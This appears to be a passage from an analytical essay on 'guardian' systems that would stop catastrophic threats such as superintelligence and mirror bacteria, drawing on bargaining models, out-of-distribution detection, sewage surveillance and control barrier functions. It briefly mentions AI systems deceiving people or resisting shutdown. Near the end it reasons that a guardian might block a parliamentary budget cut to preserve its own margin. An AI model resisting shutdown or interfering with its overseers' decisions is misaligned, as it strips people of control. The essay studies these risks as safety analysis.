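A state that foresees a threat must also weigh the damage a fight would do. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that even two well-informed states may fight when power shifts too far and too fast. The declining state might be willing to live with a rising rival that promised to stay generous, but nothing will hold the rival to its promise once it is strong. Delaney sees the same problem with superintelligence, because it is hard to imagine what the United States could do beforehand that would still bind it once it had overwhelming power.

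A simplified version shows when a defender accepts decline. Suppose that, at any date, the future the two states share is worth 100. A war destroys 10 of that, and the winner takes the remaining 90. The defender would win today with a chance of 60 per cent, so fighting now is worth 54 to it. Its chance is falling steadily towards 10 per cent. By then the rival could expect 81 from a war, and it won't settle for less. The defender should fight now if

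value of fighting now > 100 − the rival's best claim, discounted to today

because the right-hand side is the most it can hope to get from peace. The rival's best claim may come from fighting now, which is worth 36 to it, or from waiting until it is stronger.

| Length of the decline | Yearly discount | Destroyed by war | Rival's best claim, counted today | Most the defender can get from peace | Value of fighting now | Choice |
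|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 10 | 63 | 37 | 54 | fight |
| 25 years | 5% | 10 | 36 | 64 | 54 | accept |
| 25 years | 1% | 10 | 63 | 37 | 54 | fight |
| 25 years | none | 40 | 54 | 46 | 36 | accept |

With a 5 per cent discount, the defender fights to prevent a fast decline but may accept a slow one, even though both leave it equally weak. A more far-sighted defender, with a discount of 1 per cent, fights to prevent the slow decline too. Foresight therefore overcomes this kind of passivity, but only by starting a war 25 years before the rival reaches full strength. If war destroys 40 rather than 10, even a defender that doesn't discount the future prefers decline, however fast it comes. A state considering missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres may well be in that position.

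### Losing one slice at a time

In Powell's problem the rival grows stronger by itself. A rival can also grow stronger because of what the defender gives up, as when a state surrenders land that contains its fortresses. James Fearon, another political scientist, analysed this case in a 1996 paper on bargaining over objects that influence future bargaining power. He showed that if power changes smoothly with each concession, the defender can lose a great deal through a series of small concessions without a war, even though both sides foresee the whole series.

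Suppose a defender holds 50 of 100 provinces, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of them. The winner takes everything, but war permanently reduces the defender's payoff by the equivalent of 20 provinces. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 provinces to it. Each year the rival demands a few provinces and threatens war. The defender's gamma is 0.9 a year, so this year makes up a tenth of the value of its future and later years make up the rest.

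If the defender gives up two provinces, it keeps 48 this year, and next year fighting will be worth 28 to it. The total is 0.1 × 48 + 0.9 × 28 = 30, the same as it could get by fighting now, so it has no reason to refuse. If the rival asks for three, the total is 0.1 × 47 + 0.9 × 27 = 29, and the defender fights. The rival therefore asks for two every year. After 15 years the defender has 20 provinces left, fighting is worth nothing to it, and the rival can demand the rest at once.

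The defender foresaw all of this in the first year. If the defender had a longer horizon, with gamma at 0.99, the rival could take only one province every five years, but it would still get them all. The defender would fight for a province that mattered much more than the others. If losing a single mountain pass would cut the defender's chance of victory from 50 to 20 per cent, giving up the pass would leave the defender with 0.1 × 49 + 0.9 × 0 = 4.9, far less than 30.

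Computing power resembles the provinces in some ways, since each chip that a defender lets its rival buy makes the rival a little harder to stop. Whether a red line can work therefore depends on how ability grows. If it grows smoothly with computing power and research effort, no single purchase is worth a war, and Hendrycks's critics are right to expect the rival to advance in small steps. If a recursion produces a sudden leap in ability, that leap is like the mountain pass, and a far-sighted state has a reason to fight to prevent it. The state would have to know at what point the leap would happen, and see the rival approaching that point in time to act.

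Fearon's defender accepts the bargain because it gives up provinces slowly and enjoys the rest for years. A guardian gets no benefit from a rival's chips while it waits, so it should be more willing to act. It will still hold back if acting would do more damage than it expects to prevent.

A longer objective horizon therefore helps most when the threat is clear and early action does little damage. It does not fix an outdated alarm level, which somebody has to change in the guardian's mandate. It also doesn't help when the evidence stays ambiguous or when stopping the rival means a ruinous war. Those two problems come from the contest itself, and states can reduce them only by changing its terms. For example, they could agree to inspections while both sides are weak, or draw the line at a point where they can stop a project by refusing a shipment of chips rather than bombing a city's power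 supply.

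## Threats with no precedent, and the case of new pathogens

When a danger is new, a guardian may not know what to watch for. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considers disasters that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience, but Bostrom says this "reactive approach" is "unworkable" for such disasters. He argues that people need to anticipate new types of threat and accept the costs of acting before anything goes wrong.

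He rejects a way of learning, so his argument doesn't apply directly to machines that are reactive in the sense of following a fixed rule. A fire sprinkler doesn't learn from fires, but it can put out a building's first fire because its designers knew about fires in other buildings.

### What experience cannot teach

Bostrom's claim combines two points. The first is that nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, even if it is a kind people understand well, such as nuclear war. The second is that most of these risks have no earlier example, which makes it hard to take them seriously or to know what they would look like.

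Having no precedent and allowing no second chance are separate features of a threat. A virus that spread by a route no known virus uses would have no precedent, but if it killed one person in a thousand, the survivors could learn from it. An asteroid ten kilometres across might leave no survivors, but astronomers know what to look for. A guardian has to succeed the first time against a threat that allows no second chance, but of the two features, only the lack of precedent makes a threat hard to recognise.

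One reply to Bostrom is that large disasters often have smaller precursors. He accepts this for some risks, including asteroids. In 1908, an object about 60 metres across flattened trees over a radius of 40 kilometres in Siberia. He cites an estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years. Nobody has recorded an impact that large, but scientists can study smaller ones and old craters. Engineered plagues have precursors in natural epidemics. Bostrom also lists takeover by a badly designed superintelligence, which arguably has minor precursors in the AI systems that have deceived people or resisted shutdown.

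A precursor helps only if it works the same way as the disaster and comes early enough for people to respond. People can learn about faulty air filters from a laboratory leak of an ordinary germ, but they learn very little about a germ that no immune system can recognise. Anything that copies itself may also have no small version, because the first example can grow into the disaster. The reply weakens Bostrom's claim that most such risks lack a precedent, but some dangers may still come without a useful precursor.

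### Why a longer horizon does not help

Suppose a disaster in ten years would do a million units of harm, and a guardian gives it a 1 per cent chance. The expected harm counts as about 3,500 units today if gamma is 0.9 a year, and about 9,000 if gamma is 0.99. But if the guardian has never thought of the disaster, it puts the chance at zero, and the expected harm is zero whatever gamma is.

The guardian could reserve some probability for dangers it hasn't thought of. Bostrom similarly lists "Something unforeseen" under each of his four kinds of existential disaster. A far-sighted guardian would then care about unforeseen dangers but still wouldn't know which laboratory to inspect. It could support defences that don't depend on identifying the threat, or treat everything unfamiliar as suspicious, which would greatly widen its activity.

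New threats also vary in speed. American doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but HIV, the virus that causes it, had already been spreading among people for decades. People can carry the virus for years without feeling ill, and the infections that eventually kill them are often already familiar to doctors. A guardian in 1960 that cared about the next thousand years would have had good reason to stop HIV but would not have known that it existed. A new respiratory virus can cross the world in a few months. A guardian with a six-month horizon would care about it from the start, so the difficulty would be recognising it in time.

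Even familiar diseases can be recognised late. According to *Setting a baseline for global urban virome surveillance in sewage*, research after recent outbreaks of Ebola, Zika and yellow fever showed that all three had circulated for long periods before anyone noticed. Doctors had known about these diseases for decades, but health services mostly test for common conditions and expand testing once an outbreak is under way, because testing everyone for everything costs too much.

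### Three ways to recognise a threat

A guardian can recognise a threat by its likeness to known cases, by its departure from what is normal, or by reasoning from its mechanism, meaning how it would do harm. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom, for example, could compare it with pictures of poisonous ones, notice that it looks different from every other mushroom in the wood, or analyse it and find a chemical that would stop a person's liver from working.

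Comparing possible threats with a list of known cases usually takes the fewest resources of any method, and it gives few false alarms if the list is precise. But it can miss anything that isn't on the list. For example, screening against lists of dangerous biological agents missed altered versions of listed agents until somebody updated the screening.

US oversight of risky biological research used to centre on a limited list of regulated pathogens, but new rules centre on what the research could lead to, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) denies federal money to research that would make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways and could have serious consequences for society. The policy can therefore cover agents that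 nobody has made yet.

But somebody has to predict those consequences, and the policy gives the task first to the researchers. They must assess their own projects before applying for money and keep reassessing them. If the work may have become dangerous in the policy's sense, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Their institutions must certify the assessments, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. Predicting what an experiment might produce takes expertise that checking a list of germs does not, and the person who knows most about the experiment may be the one who wants the grant.

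### Can a machine learn to notice anything new?

A guardian that looks for departures from normal seems not to need examples of the threat, because it only has to learn what ordinary data looks like. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. They train a system on data from one source, or "distribution", and want it to flag data from any other.

Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) when a system could be guaranteed to learn to detect data unlike its training data. Fang, Li and Liu continued the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They identify a condition necessary for such learning and prove that the learning is impossible in several situations. Their definition of "learnable" is demanding. As the system sees more ordinary examples, its error rate must approach the lowest rate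 that any rule available to it could achieve, whatever the new data turns out to be.

A simple example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose an instrument gives readings from 0 to 10, and ordinary samples are spread evenly over that range. Once the detector is in use, half the samples it tests will be dangerous. In one possible world, the dangerous samples all read between 0 and 2, and in another, between 8 and 10. The detector was trained only on ordinary samples, which have the same readings in both worlds.

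| Rule | Errors if danger reads 0 to 2 | Errors if danger reads 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| flag 0 to 2 | 10% | 60% |
| flag 8 to 10 | 60% | 10% |
| flag both ends | 20% | 20% |
| flag nothing | 50% | 50% |

The best possible error rate is 10 per cent in each world, but no single rule achieves it in both. A billion more training samples would not help, because they would all be ordinary and contain no information about which end is dangerous.

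The detector in this example struggles because ordinary and dangerous readings overlap. But a detector can also fail without any overlap if its rules are too simple. Suppose ordinary samples read either 2 to 4 or 6 to 8, and the detector can only learn a single range of acceptable readings. If it accepts everything from 2 to 8, it will catch a new danger that reads 9 but miss one that reads 5. To catch the second danger, it would have to reject half the ordinary samples. The best range again depends on the new danger's reading, which the detector has no data on.

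Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their theorems may not hold in practice. Designers often know something about what new data will look like, or can choose measurements that separate it from ordinary data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic", given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive if the number of training examples needed can vary from case to case (non-uniform learning), rather than being fixed for all cases (uniform learning).

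That is encouraging for engineers but less useful to a guardian that has to succeed the first time. If the number of examples it needs depends on a situation it can't identify, it won't know when it has seen enough, and in the example with the instrument, no number would be enough.

The theorems leave open that a guardian could catch some new threats, but they show that ordinary data alone can't always guarantee detection, and that a guardian may need some idea of what a threat would look like. Even a perfect detector would only identify things as new, and most new things are harmless.

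### Looking for unknown viruses in sewage

Public-health researchers are already trying to find viruses that nobody has described. A standard laboratory test detects the genetic material of one known virus. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads short stretches of all the genetic material in a sample, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. They often sample sewage, because it contains traces from people who feel well or never see a doctor.

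*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes one such network, CASPER. Between December 2023 and December 2025, it collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, or roughly 4 per cent of the American population. For each sample, the researchers read about a billion pairs of short genetic fragments. The results followed the rise and fall of influenza A and the virus that causes Covid-19, as measured by other methods. This shows that the network can track known viruses, which is a necessary step, but not that it can detect an unknown one.

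How early such a network could detect a new virus depends on how much of the virus ends up in the samples. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from four studies with figures on how many people were infected with each of 11 human viruses. They estimated what share of the genetic material came from each virus, and used this to estimate the method's sensitivity and cost.

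Suppose, using invented numbers, that one fragment pair in every 100 million comes from the virus when 1 per cent of people are infected, and that this share is proportional to the number infected. If analysts need ten such pairs to be confident, a sample of a billion pairs is just enough to detect the virus at 1 per cent infection. To detect it at 0.1 per cent, they would need ten billion pairs, so the sequencing would cost about ten times as much.

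The gain depends on how fast the virus spreads. Infections must double about 3.3 times to increase tenfold. If they double every three days, the extra money buys ten days of warning, and the laboratory may spend a week of that processing the sample. If they double every year, as they might with a slow virus like HIV, the same money buys more than three years. The two viruses could be equally unfamiliar, but the guardian would have far more time to respond to the slow one.

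The analysts also have to decide which unfamiliar fragments matter. *Unveiling the global urban virome through wastewater metagenomics* reports more than 2,500 species of virus in sewage collected from 62 cities between 2017 and 2019. The mixture differed between cities and changed over time, so finding a virus that is new to one city's sewage is not rare. Another review, *Revealing the hidden burden*, reports that sequencing has uncovered many previously unrecognised viruses, and whether many of them cause disease is still uncertain.

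Growth is a better warning than novelty alone. If the share of an unknown virus doubles every week, it is probably spreading, and a chart that adds up small deviations could detect the trend. But a spreading virus may not be a threat to people. The emerging viruses found in the sewage of the 62 cities included tomato brown rugose fruit virus, which infects tomato plants. Farmers have good reason to worry about it, but a guardian shouldn't quarantine a city over it.

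To find out whether an unknown virus makes people ill, researchers have to use evidence such as hospital records. They can also compare it with known viruses. Most new viruses have known relatives, so they are only partly new. The virus that causes Covid-19 was new in 2019, but scientists could see that it was a coronavirus as soon as they read its genetic sequence.

### Mirror life: a warning before any example

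Some threats, such as mirror bacteria, have no precedent. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution couldn't produce one from present-day life, because it works in small steps and couldn't reverse all the molecules at once.

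In December 2024, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, warned against making a mirror bacterium. Immune systems largely recognise invaders by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes, so the defences of people, animals and plants might not respond to it properly. The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might fail for the same reason, and the bacterium could then spread through the environment like an invasive species. The researchers say they can't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs might protect some people or crops, but nobody could treat all the world's soil and water.

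Most of the researchers were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They now think nobody should make one unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe.

Neither of the other two methods would have identified this danger. Mirror bacteria were not on any list of known diseases, and a sewage survey might not detect them. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarises an expert meeting chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, states that current surveillance methods detect only molecules of the natural handedness. A guardian that relied on these methods could compare every sample with its records of normal sewage and find nothing unusual.

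Once people understand the mechanism, however, they can design a test for something that doesn't exist yet. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) proposes adding fluorescent dyes to a sample. When a dye attaches to DNA, the light it emits can rotate in one direction or the other, depending on which way the DNA twists. The researchers think a test would need several dyes, because some ordinary microbes have membranes of the opposite handedness to those of bacteria and could cause a false alarm. With such a test, a guardian could look for a previously unknown danger by comparison, although the best instruments exist only as laboratory versions.

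### From a warning to a ban

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which were already in use when experts warned about them. Experts warned about mirror life before anyone could make it, and several governments and international bodies have responded. As MacKenzie and colleagues recount, Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. In February 2026, an American and a Chinese organisation jointly called for international rules. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends that governments agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

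The American research policy of July 2026 goes further. In a footnote, it classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research, which makes that work ineligible for federal money. But the policy cannot stop privately funded research. Doing that would take further legislation, according to another footnote.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, make almost the same argument about mirror life that Bostrom made about existential risks in general. They say that waiting to react would be ineffective because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and they expect few reliable warning signs before then. They therefore want governments to begin work now on measures that take a long time, such as treaties and laws.

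Here a guardian would need both a long horizon and the ability to recognise the danger. Suppose somebody could make a mirror bacterium in ten years, and a treaty to prevent it would take eight. A guardian that cared only about the coming year might see no reason to start work on the treaty, even if it understood the biology perfectly. A far-sighted guardian that didn't know the biology would not start either.

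### How far to trust an argument from mechanism

The same facts about mirror life once led people to think it could be harmless. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm for it in *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis. They suggested that mirror life could be self-contained and wouldn't affect other life, because its molecules wouldn't fit together with natural ones. Church later joined Adamala and her colleagues in their warning. The early discussion had left out the danger of something that can copy itself and that nothing else can break down.

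The new argument could contain errors too. The experts at the British meeting pointed out that the mismatch might make it harder for a mirror bacterium to harm its host, and that nobody knows which effect would matter more. They thought some existing antibiotics could cure an infection. They also thought mirror organisms were at least decades away, while Adamala and her colleagues wrote that they were at least a decade away. They noted that people won't understand many of the risks unless someone makes a mirror organism, which everyone worried about the danger wants to prevent.

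Scientists can still test parts of the argument without creating mirror bacteria. *Microbial Primer* explains that the mismatch is symmetrical, so a natural bacterium surrounded by mirror molecules faces much the same difficulties as a mirror bacterium surrounded by natural ones. If experiments showed that natural bacteria barely grow among mirror molecules, the case for a ban would be weaker.

A guardian would also have to choose among many such warnings. Science Focus reports that scientists first warned against making mirror life in 1992, more than thirty years before anyone published a thorough analysis. The warning was then one speculation among many. In 2002, Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of tiny self-replicating robots at the top of his list of sudden disasters, and nobody has built such robots. He also recalls that the makers of the first atomic bomb worried that it might set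 fire to the atmosphere, which scientists now know is physically impossible. Better reasoning about how each disaster would happen removed the fear about the atmosphere and strengthened the one about mirror life.

The warning about mirror bacteria is unusually convincing because many of the people who made it had wanted mirror bacteria to be safe. A ban would also sacrifice relatively little. Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in mirror bacteria that scientists couldn't get in other ways, and they want research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, to continue. A similar argument against a profitable technology would meet much more resistance. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, two former biosecurity advisers to the American government observe that well-informed people often disagree about dangerous research partly because their values differ.

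A guardian that reasoned from mechanism would first need to consider the right theory. The guardrail that Bengio and his colleagues tested ignores theories that seem too improbable, and in 1992 it might well have ignored this one. The guardian would also need to understand biology well enough to work out how an organism that has never existed could defeat every immune system on Earth. That knowledge would be dangerous if anyone stole it, even if the guardian cared about nothing beyond the end of the day.

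## Rules checked moment by moment that keep a system safe for years

The dilemma's fourth premise is that a guardian can act early enough against slow threats only by becoming a long-range planner. The best technical reply comes from control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and regulate power stations. For some machines, they can write a rule about the present moment that keeps the machine safe for as long as it follows the rule.

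### A car that stops in time without looking ahead

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 6 metres per second every second. If v is the speed and a is the strongest braking, the car needs this distance to stop:

v²/2a = 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres

One automatic braking system predicts when the car will hit a wall and brakes fully once the impact is two seconds away. At 30 metres per second, it starts braking 60 metres from the wall, which is 15 metres too late, and the car hits the wall at about 13 metres per second. The system stops the car in time at any speed up to 24 metres per second, so its makers could test it in town for years without noticing the fault.

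Another system continuously measures the speed v and the distance d to the wall, without making predictions. It keeps v² at or below 2ad by braking fully whenever the two are equal. At 30 metres per second, this happens 75 metres from the wall. Under full braking, each metre of travel reduces both v² and 2ad by 2a, so they stay equal until both reach zero, and the car stops just short of the wall.

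This system has no memory or forecast range, and its objective doesn't include the future. It still acts in time because its formula includes the stopping distance. It maintains a condition on the present state, which engineers call a safety certificate, without predicting any harm. It therefore doesn't fit the dilemma's assumption that a short-sighted guardian acts only on harm it expects within a time H.

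The condition has to be the right one, however. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues, 2024) discusses a cruise-control rule that requires a gap in proportion to the car's speed. Suppose the gap must be at least one second's travel, and a car doing 30 metres per second comes up 32 metres behind a lorry doing 10. The car satisfies the rule, which requires only 30 metres. But even if it brakes fully, at 6 metres per second squared, the gap will shrink by 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres before the car slows to the lorry's speed, so they collide. Adding this braking distance to the required gap, which makes it 63 metres, fixes the rule. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) also allows for the vehicle in front braking as hard as it can.

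### The point of no return

The car travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres from the wall, hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics associated with Jean-Pierre Aubin, separates such states from those in which safety is still possible. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits for ever. For the car, it is every combination of speed and distance where v² is at most 2ad.

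*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a way to find the kernel by elimination. Applied to the car, it would work as follows:

1. List every combination of speed and distance in which the car has not crashed.
2. Cross out those from which every possible action leads to a crash at the next step.
3. Cross out those from which every possible action leads to a crash or to a combination already crossed out.
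4. Repeat until there is nothing more to cross out.

Each round accounts for one more step into the future. The finished list therefore reflects the car's whole future, but the car only has to look up its present state.

In *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), the system is a lake beside a farm. Outside its kernel, "even the most severe control" cannot keep the system within its limits. To improve matters, the paper mentions relaxing the limits, allowing more effective controls and changing how the system behaves. For the car, these could mean accepting a gentle bump, fitting better brakes or rebuilding the road uphill.

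The kernel can also be empty, in which case the system eventually leaves its limits wherever it starts. If those limits enclose a bounded region, *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* shows that the system can stay inside only up to some maximum time. A guardian of such a system could only delay its exit, though Goertzel wanted no more than a delay from his Nanny.

### Why a limit on the rate of change is enough

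Engineers usually enforce such limits with a *control barrier function*, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define and survey. This is a formula, h, that gives a positive number when the system is inside its safe region and zero at the edge. For the car, h can be d − v²/2a, the number of metres to spare after an emergency stop. The controller must always satisfy

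dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α(h) is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. In the simplest case, α(h) is a constant times h. If that constant is 1 per second, a car with 30 metres to spare may lose its margin at up to 30 metres per second, and a car with 3 metres to spare at up to 3. When h is zero, the permitted rate of loss is also zero, so h cannot become negative. A car that always lost its margin at the fastest permitted rate would still have about 20 centimetres of its original 30 metres after five seconds, and the margin would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

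The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in the 1940s that it is enough to check the edge, where h must not be falling. The newer condition applies throughout the safe region, so the controller can start braking gently before it reaches the edge. For a car doing 30 metres per second, the condition requires braking of at least 6 × (1 − h/30):

| Distance to the wall | Metres to spare (h) | Least braking required |
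|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 45 | none |
| 105 m | 30 | none |
| 90 m | 15 | 3 m/s² |
| 80 m | 5 | 5 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 | 6 m/s² |

The brakes can always supply what the condition requires, because it never exceeds 6. This is the property that the one-second gap lacked.

Ames and colleagues also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, if any controller can keep a region safe, then a condition of this form can too, so designers lose nothing by using one. They add that a computer can choose the permitted action closest to what the driver wanted to do. A guardian built this way would leave people alone while there was plenty of margin and interfere only as much as the condition required.

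### When random events add up

The proof for the car assumes that nothing random happens. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) explains that if random shocks can be of any size, the next one always has some chance of pushing the system out of its safe region, whatever the controller does. Even if a rule keeps this chance small at each moment, the total risk can become large over time, as with the filter that let through a thousand slightly risky acts.

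Their solution is to apply the barrier condition to a probability. They define F as the chance that the system will stay safe throughout some long period, given its present state. If the designers will tolerate a 10 per cent chance of failure, the controller must satisfy

expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − 0.9)

If α multiplies by 1, F may fall by an average of up to 0.05 per unit of time when it is 0.95, but it may not fall on average when it is 0.9. Below 0.9, the controller must choose actions that raise it. The proof resembles the one for the car. Whenever the average value of F is down to 0.9, the condition prevents it from falling further, so an average that starts above 0.9 never drops below it. At each moment, the controller considers only how its next action will change F, because F already accounts for the long term and the designers can calculate it in advance.

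The researchers tested this in a simulation in which a single number starts at 3, moves randomly and has to stay above 1. They compared their rule with three others. One limited only the average movement, one required the barrier condition to hold with 90 per cent probability at each moment, and one limited the average of the worst outcomes at the next step. Each controller took the riskiest action its rule allowed. The new rule kept the long-term chance of safety close to 0.9, while the others failed to keep it high at the settings the researchers chose.

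Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, added a threshold at 1.5. Once the number falls that far, the controller loses all influence and the number drifts down past 1, even though 1.5 still counts as safe. The new rule kept the long-term chance of safety at about 0.8, while under the other three rules it fell to zero.

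The difference is impressive, but the other rules wrongly treated everything above 1 as safe, which is the same sort of mistake as the one-second gap behind the lorry. A designer who had looked for the point of no return beforehand would have set the limit above 1.5. The new rule also fell short of the 0.9 that a 10 per cent tolerance implies. The paper doesn't explain why, but its theorem assumes that F changes smoothly, and the trap makes the system's behaviour change abruptly.

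The theorem also assumes that the controller can satisfy the condition at every moment, which includes raising F after a run of bad luck. This assumption is hard for a guardian to meet because F is zero after an irreversible catastrophe, and no action can raise it.

Proofs about random systems can also be wrong. Andrew Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contained a theorem that one version of the barrier condition keeps a noisy system safe with probability one. In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023), So, Clark and Fan used a simple example to show that the theorem and its proof were invalid, and they derived a corrected condition. By then, a guardian built on the original theorem might have been in charge for three years.

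### A stopping distance for chips

A guardian's version of the braking rule is never to let a project pass the last point at which the guardian can still stop it. In the earlier chip example, the company needed 60,000 chips and ordered 4,000 a month, nine months ahead.

Suppose the guardian's designers cap the company at 50,000 chips and count only those already delivered. Deliveries pass the cap in month 22, seven months after the company's last order, and the guardian can do nothing, as with the one-second gap. If the designers also count chips on order, the guardian refuses the thirteenth order, in month 13, because it would bring the total to 52,000. The company never gets more than 48,000. Chips on order are like the car's stopping distance, because they will arrive even if the guardian refuses every later order.

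To do this, the guardian needs only an up-to-date total, not a forecast, and it doesn't need to care about month 24. If the designers reward it each month for keeping the total under the cap, a refusal earns reward immediately, even with gamma at zero, while a power station that it could own in two years is still worth nothing to it. The fourth premise is therefore false as a general claim, because a guardian can prevent a harm eleven months away without planning for it.

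The guardian also has to check often enough. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) studies how measurement frequency affects safety in cruise control. A car that measures its distance once a second can travel 30 metres between measurements, so it needs an extra 30 metres of margin. If the guardian reviewed the orders only once a quarter, the company could order 12,000 chips between reviews, and the cap would have to be at least 12,000 below the danger level.

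Chips are a convenient example because they are countable, slow to arrive and easy to refuse. Other threats may lack some of these features.

### Knowing how fast a threat can grow

To calculate a stopping distance, designers need to know how the threat behaves. *Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model* (2015) makes this calculation for a mosquito-borne disease. The authorities want to keep human infections below a cap and can kill only so many mosquitoes at a time. The kernel is the set of starting infection levels, in mosquitoes and people, from which some fumigation programme can keep infections below the cap. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) allows for uncertainty about how the disease spreads by requiring a strategy that works in every scenario on an agreed list. Adding scenarios can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it, because a strategy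 has to work in all of them.

The shrinkage can be severe. Suppose a project becomes dangerous when its ability reaches 100 units, and the guardian takes six months to shut it down. The guardian must start the shutdown while the ability is no higher than 100/(1 + g)⁶, where g is the fastest monthly growth rate the designers allow for.

| Fastest monthly growth allowed for | Level at which the guardian must begin |
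|---|---|
| 10% | 56 |
| 20% | 33 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 100% | 1.6 |

If the designers allow for growth of 10 per cent a month and the project grows by 20 per cent, it will reach 100 about three months after the guardian starts to act, halfway through the shutdown. Until then, the guardian's calculations will show no problem. A rival can cause this kind of error on purpose by keeping a better training method secret, and compute limits go out of date in the same way.

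Designers can plan for the lorry's hardest possible braking because physics limits it. Nobody knows a comparable limit for a new kind of AI or germ. If designers allow for any growth rate at all, the guardian must act while the threat is still almost nothing, which means stopping nearly every project. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) offers a compromise in which the strategy needs only a chosen probability of working, such as 99 per cent. But this still requires knowing how likely each scenario is, which nobody knows for an unprecedented threat.

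For mirror bacteria, the last safe point may come before the first bacterium exists. In that case, the right certificate is simply a rule that nobody makes one. A short-sighted guardian could enforce that rule as well as a far-sighted one, but it could not have worked out that the rule was necessary.

### Measuring the right things

Wang and colleagues assume that the controller knows the system's state accurately. If errors are accidental and limited in size, designers can add a margin. If the car's sensor may be wrong by 5 metres, the car brakes 5 metres sooner. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under outside disturbances, a controller can guarantee only that the system stays within a region somewhat larger than the intended safe one, so designers should set the boundary further in.

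A rival's errors are deliberate. The rival might report 30,000 chips and hide another 30,000 in rented warehouses, and no reasonable margin covers an error whose size an opponent can choose. The guardian would have to find the warehouses, and the certificate doesn't help it do that.

A guardian may also need memory to infer the present state from old records, for example by adding up years of purchases through twelve subsidiaries. Wang and colleagues let their controller ignore the past because the present state contains everything that affects the future. That works when the present state can be read directly, as with a car whose speed and distance are on the dashboard.

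Designers may not know which quantities make up the state of an unprecedented threat. A health authority in 1960 could have satisfied every certificate it had while HIV spread, because none would have contained a term for the virus.

### Keeping the brakes working

The safe region also depends on how strong the brakes are. If ice reduces the car's braking from 6 to 2 metres per second every second, its stopping distance at 30 metres per second goes from 75 metres to 225. If the car's safety formula still uses the old braking figure, the car will start braking 75 metres from the wall and hit it at about 24 metres per second.

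An opponent can make itself harder to stop. A company could cross the point of no return without buying any chips if it moved its computers to a country that ignores the guardian's orders. It could also exploit the guardian's limited capacity to stop several projects at once. Suppose the guardian needs a month of full effort to shut down one project, and five projects come within a month of the danger level at the same time. Each would be safe on its own, but the guardian can stop only one of them in time. The certificate is therefore valid only if it covers all the projects jointly, including decoys.

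Designers might respond by including the guardian's own power in the state it monitors, which would be more accurate. But then a parliamentary vote to halve the guardian's budget would reduce the safety margin on the day it passed. If the guardian may restore the margin by any available means, mission creep returns, because the guardian has a reason to block the vote even with an objective horizon of one day.

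The designers can avoid this by listing what the guardian may do to restore the margin. It might be allowed to refuse chip orders but not to interfere with its budget. After a budget cut, it would have to make up for its weaker brakes by lowering the cap on everyone's chips. People might dislike the lower cap, but they would still be free to cut the budget.

### Who does the planning

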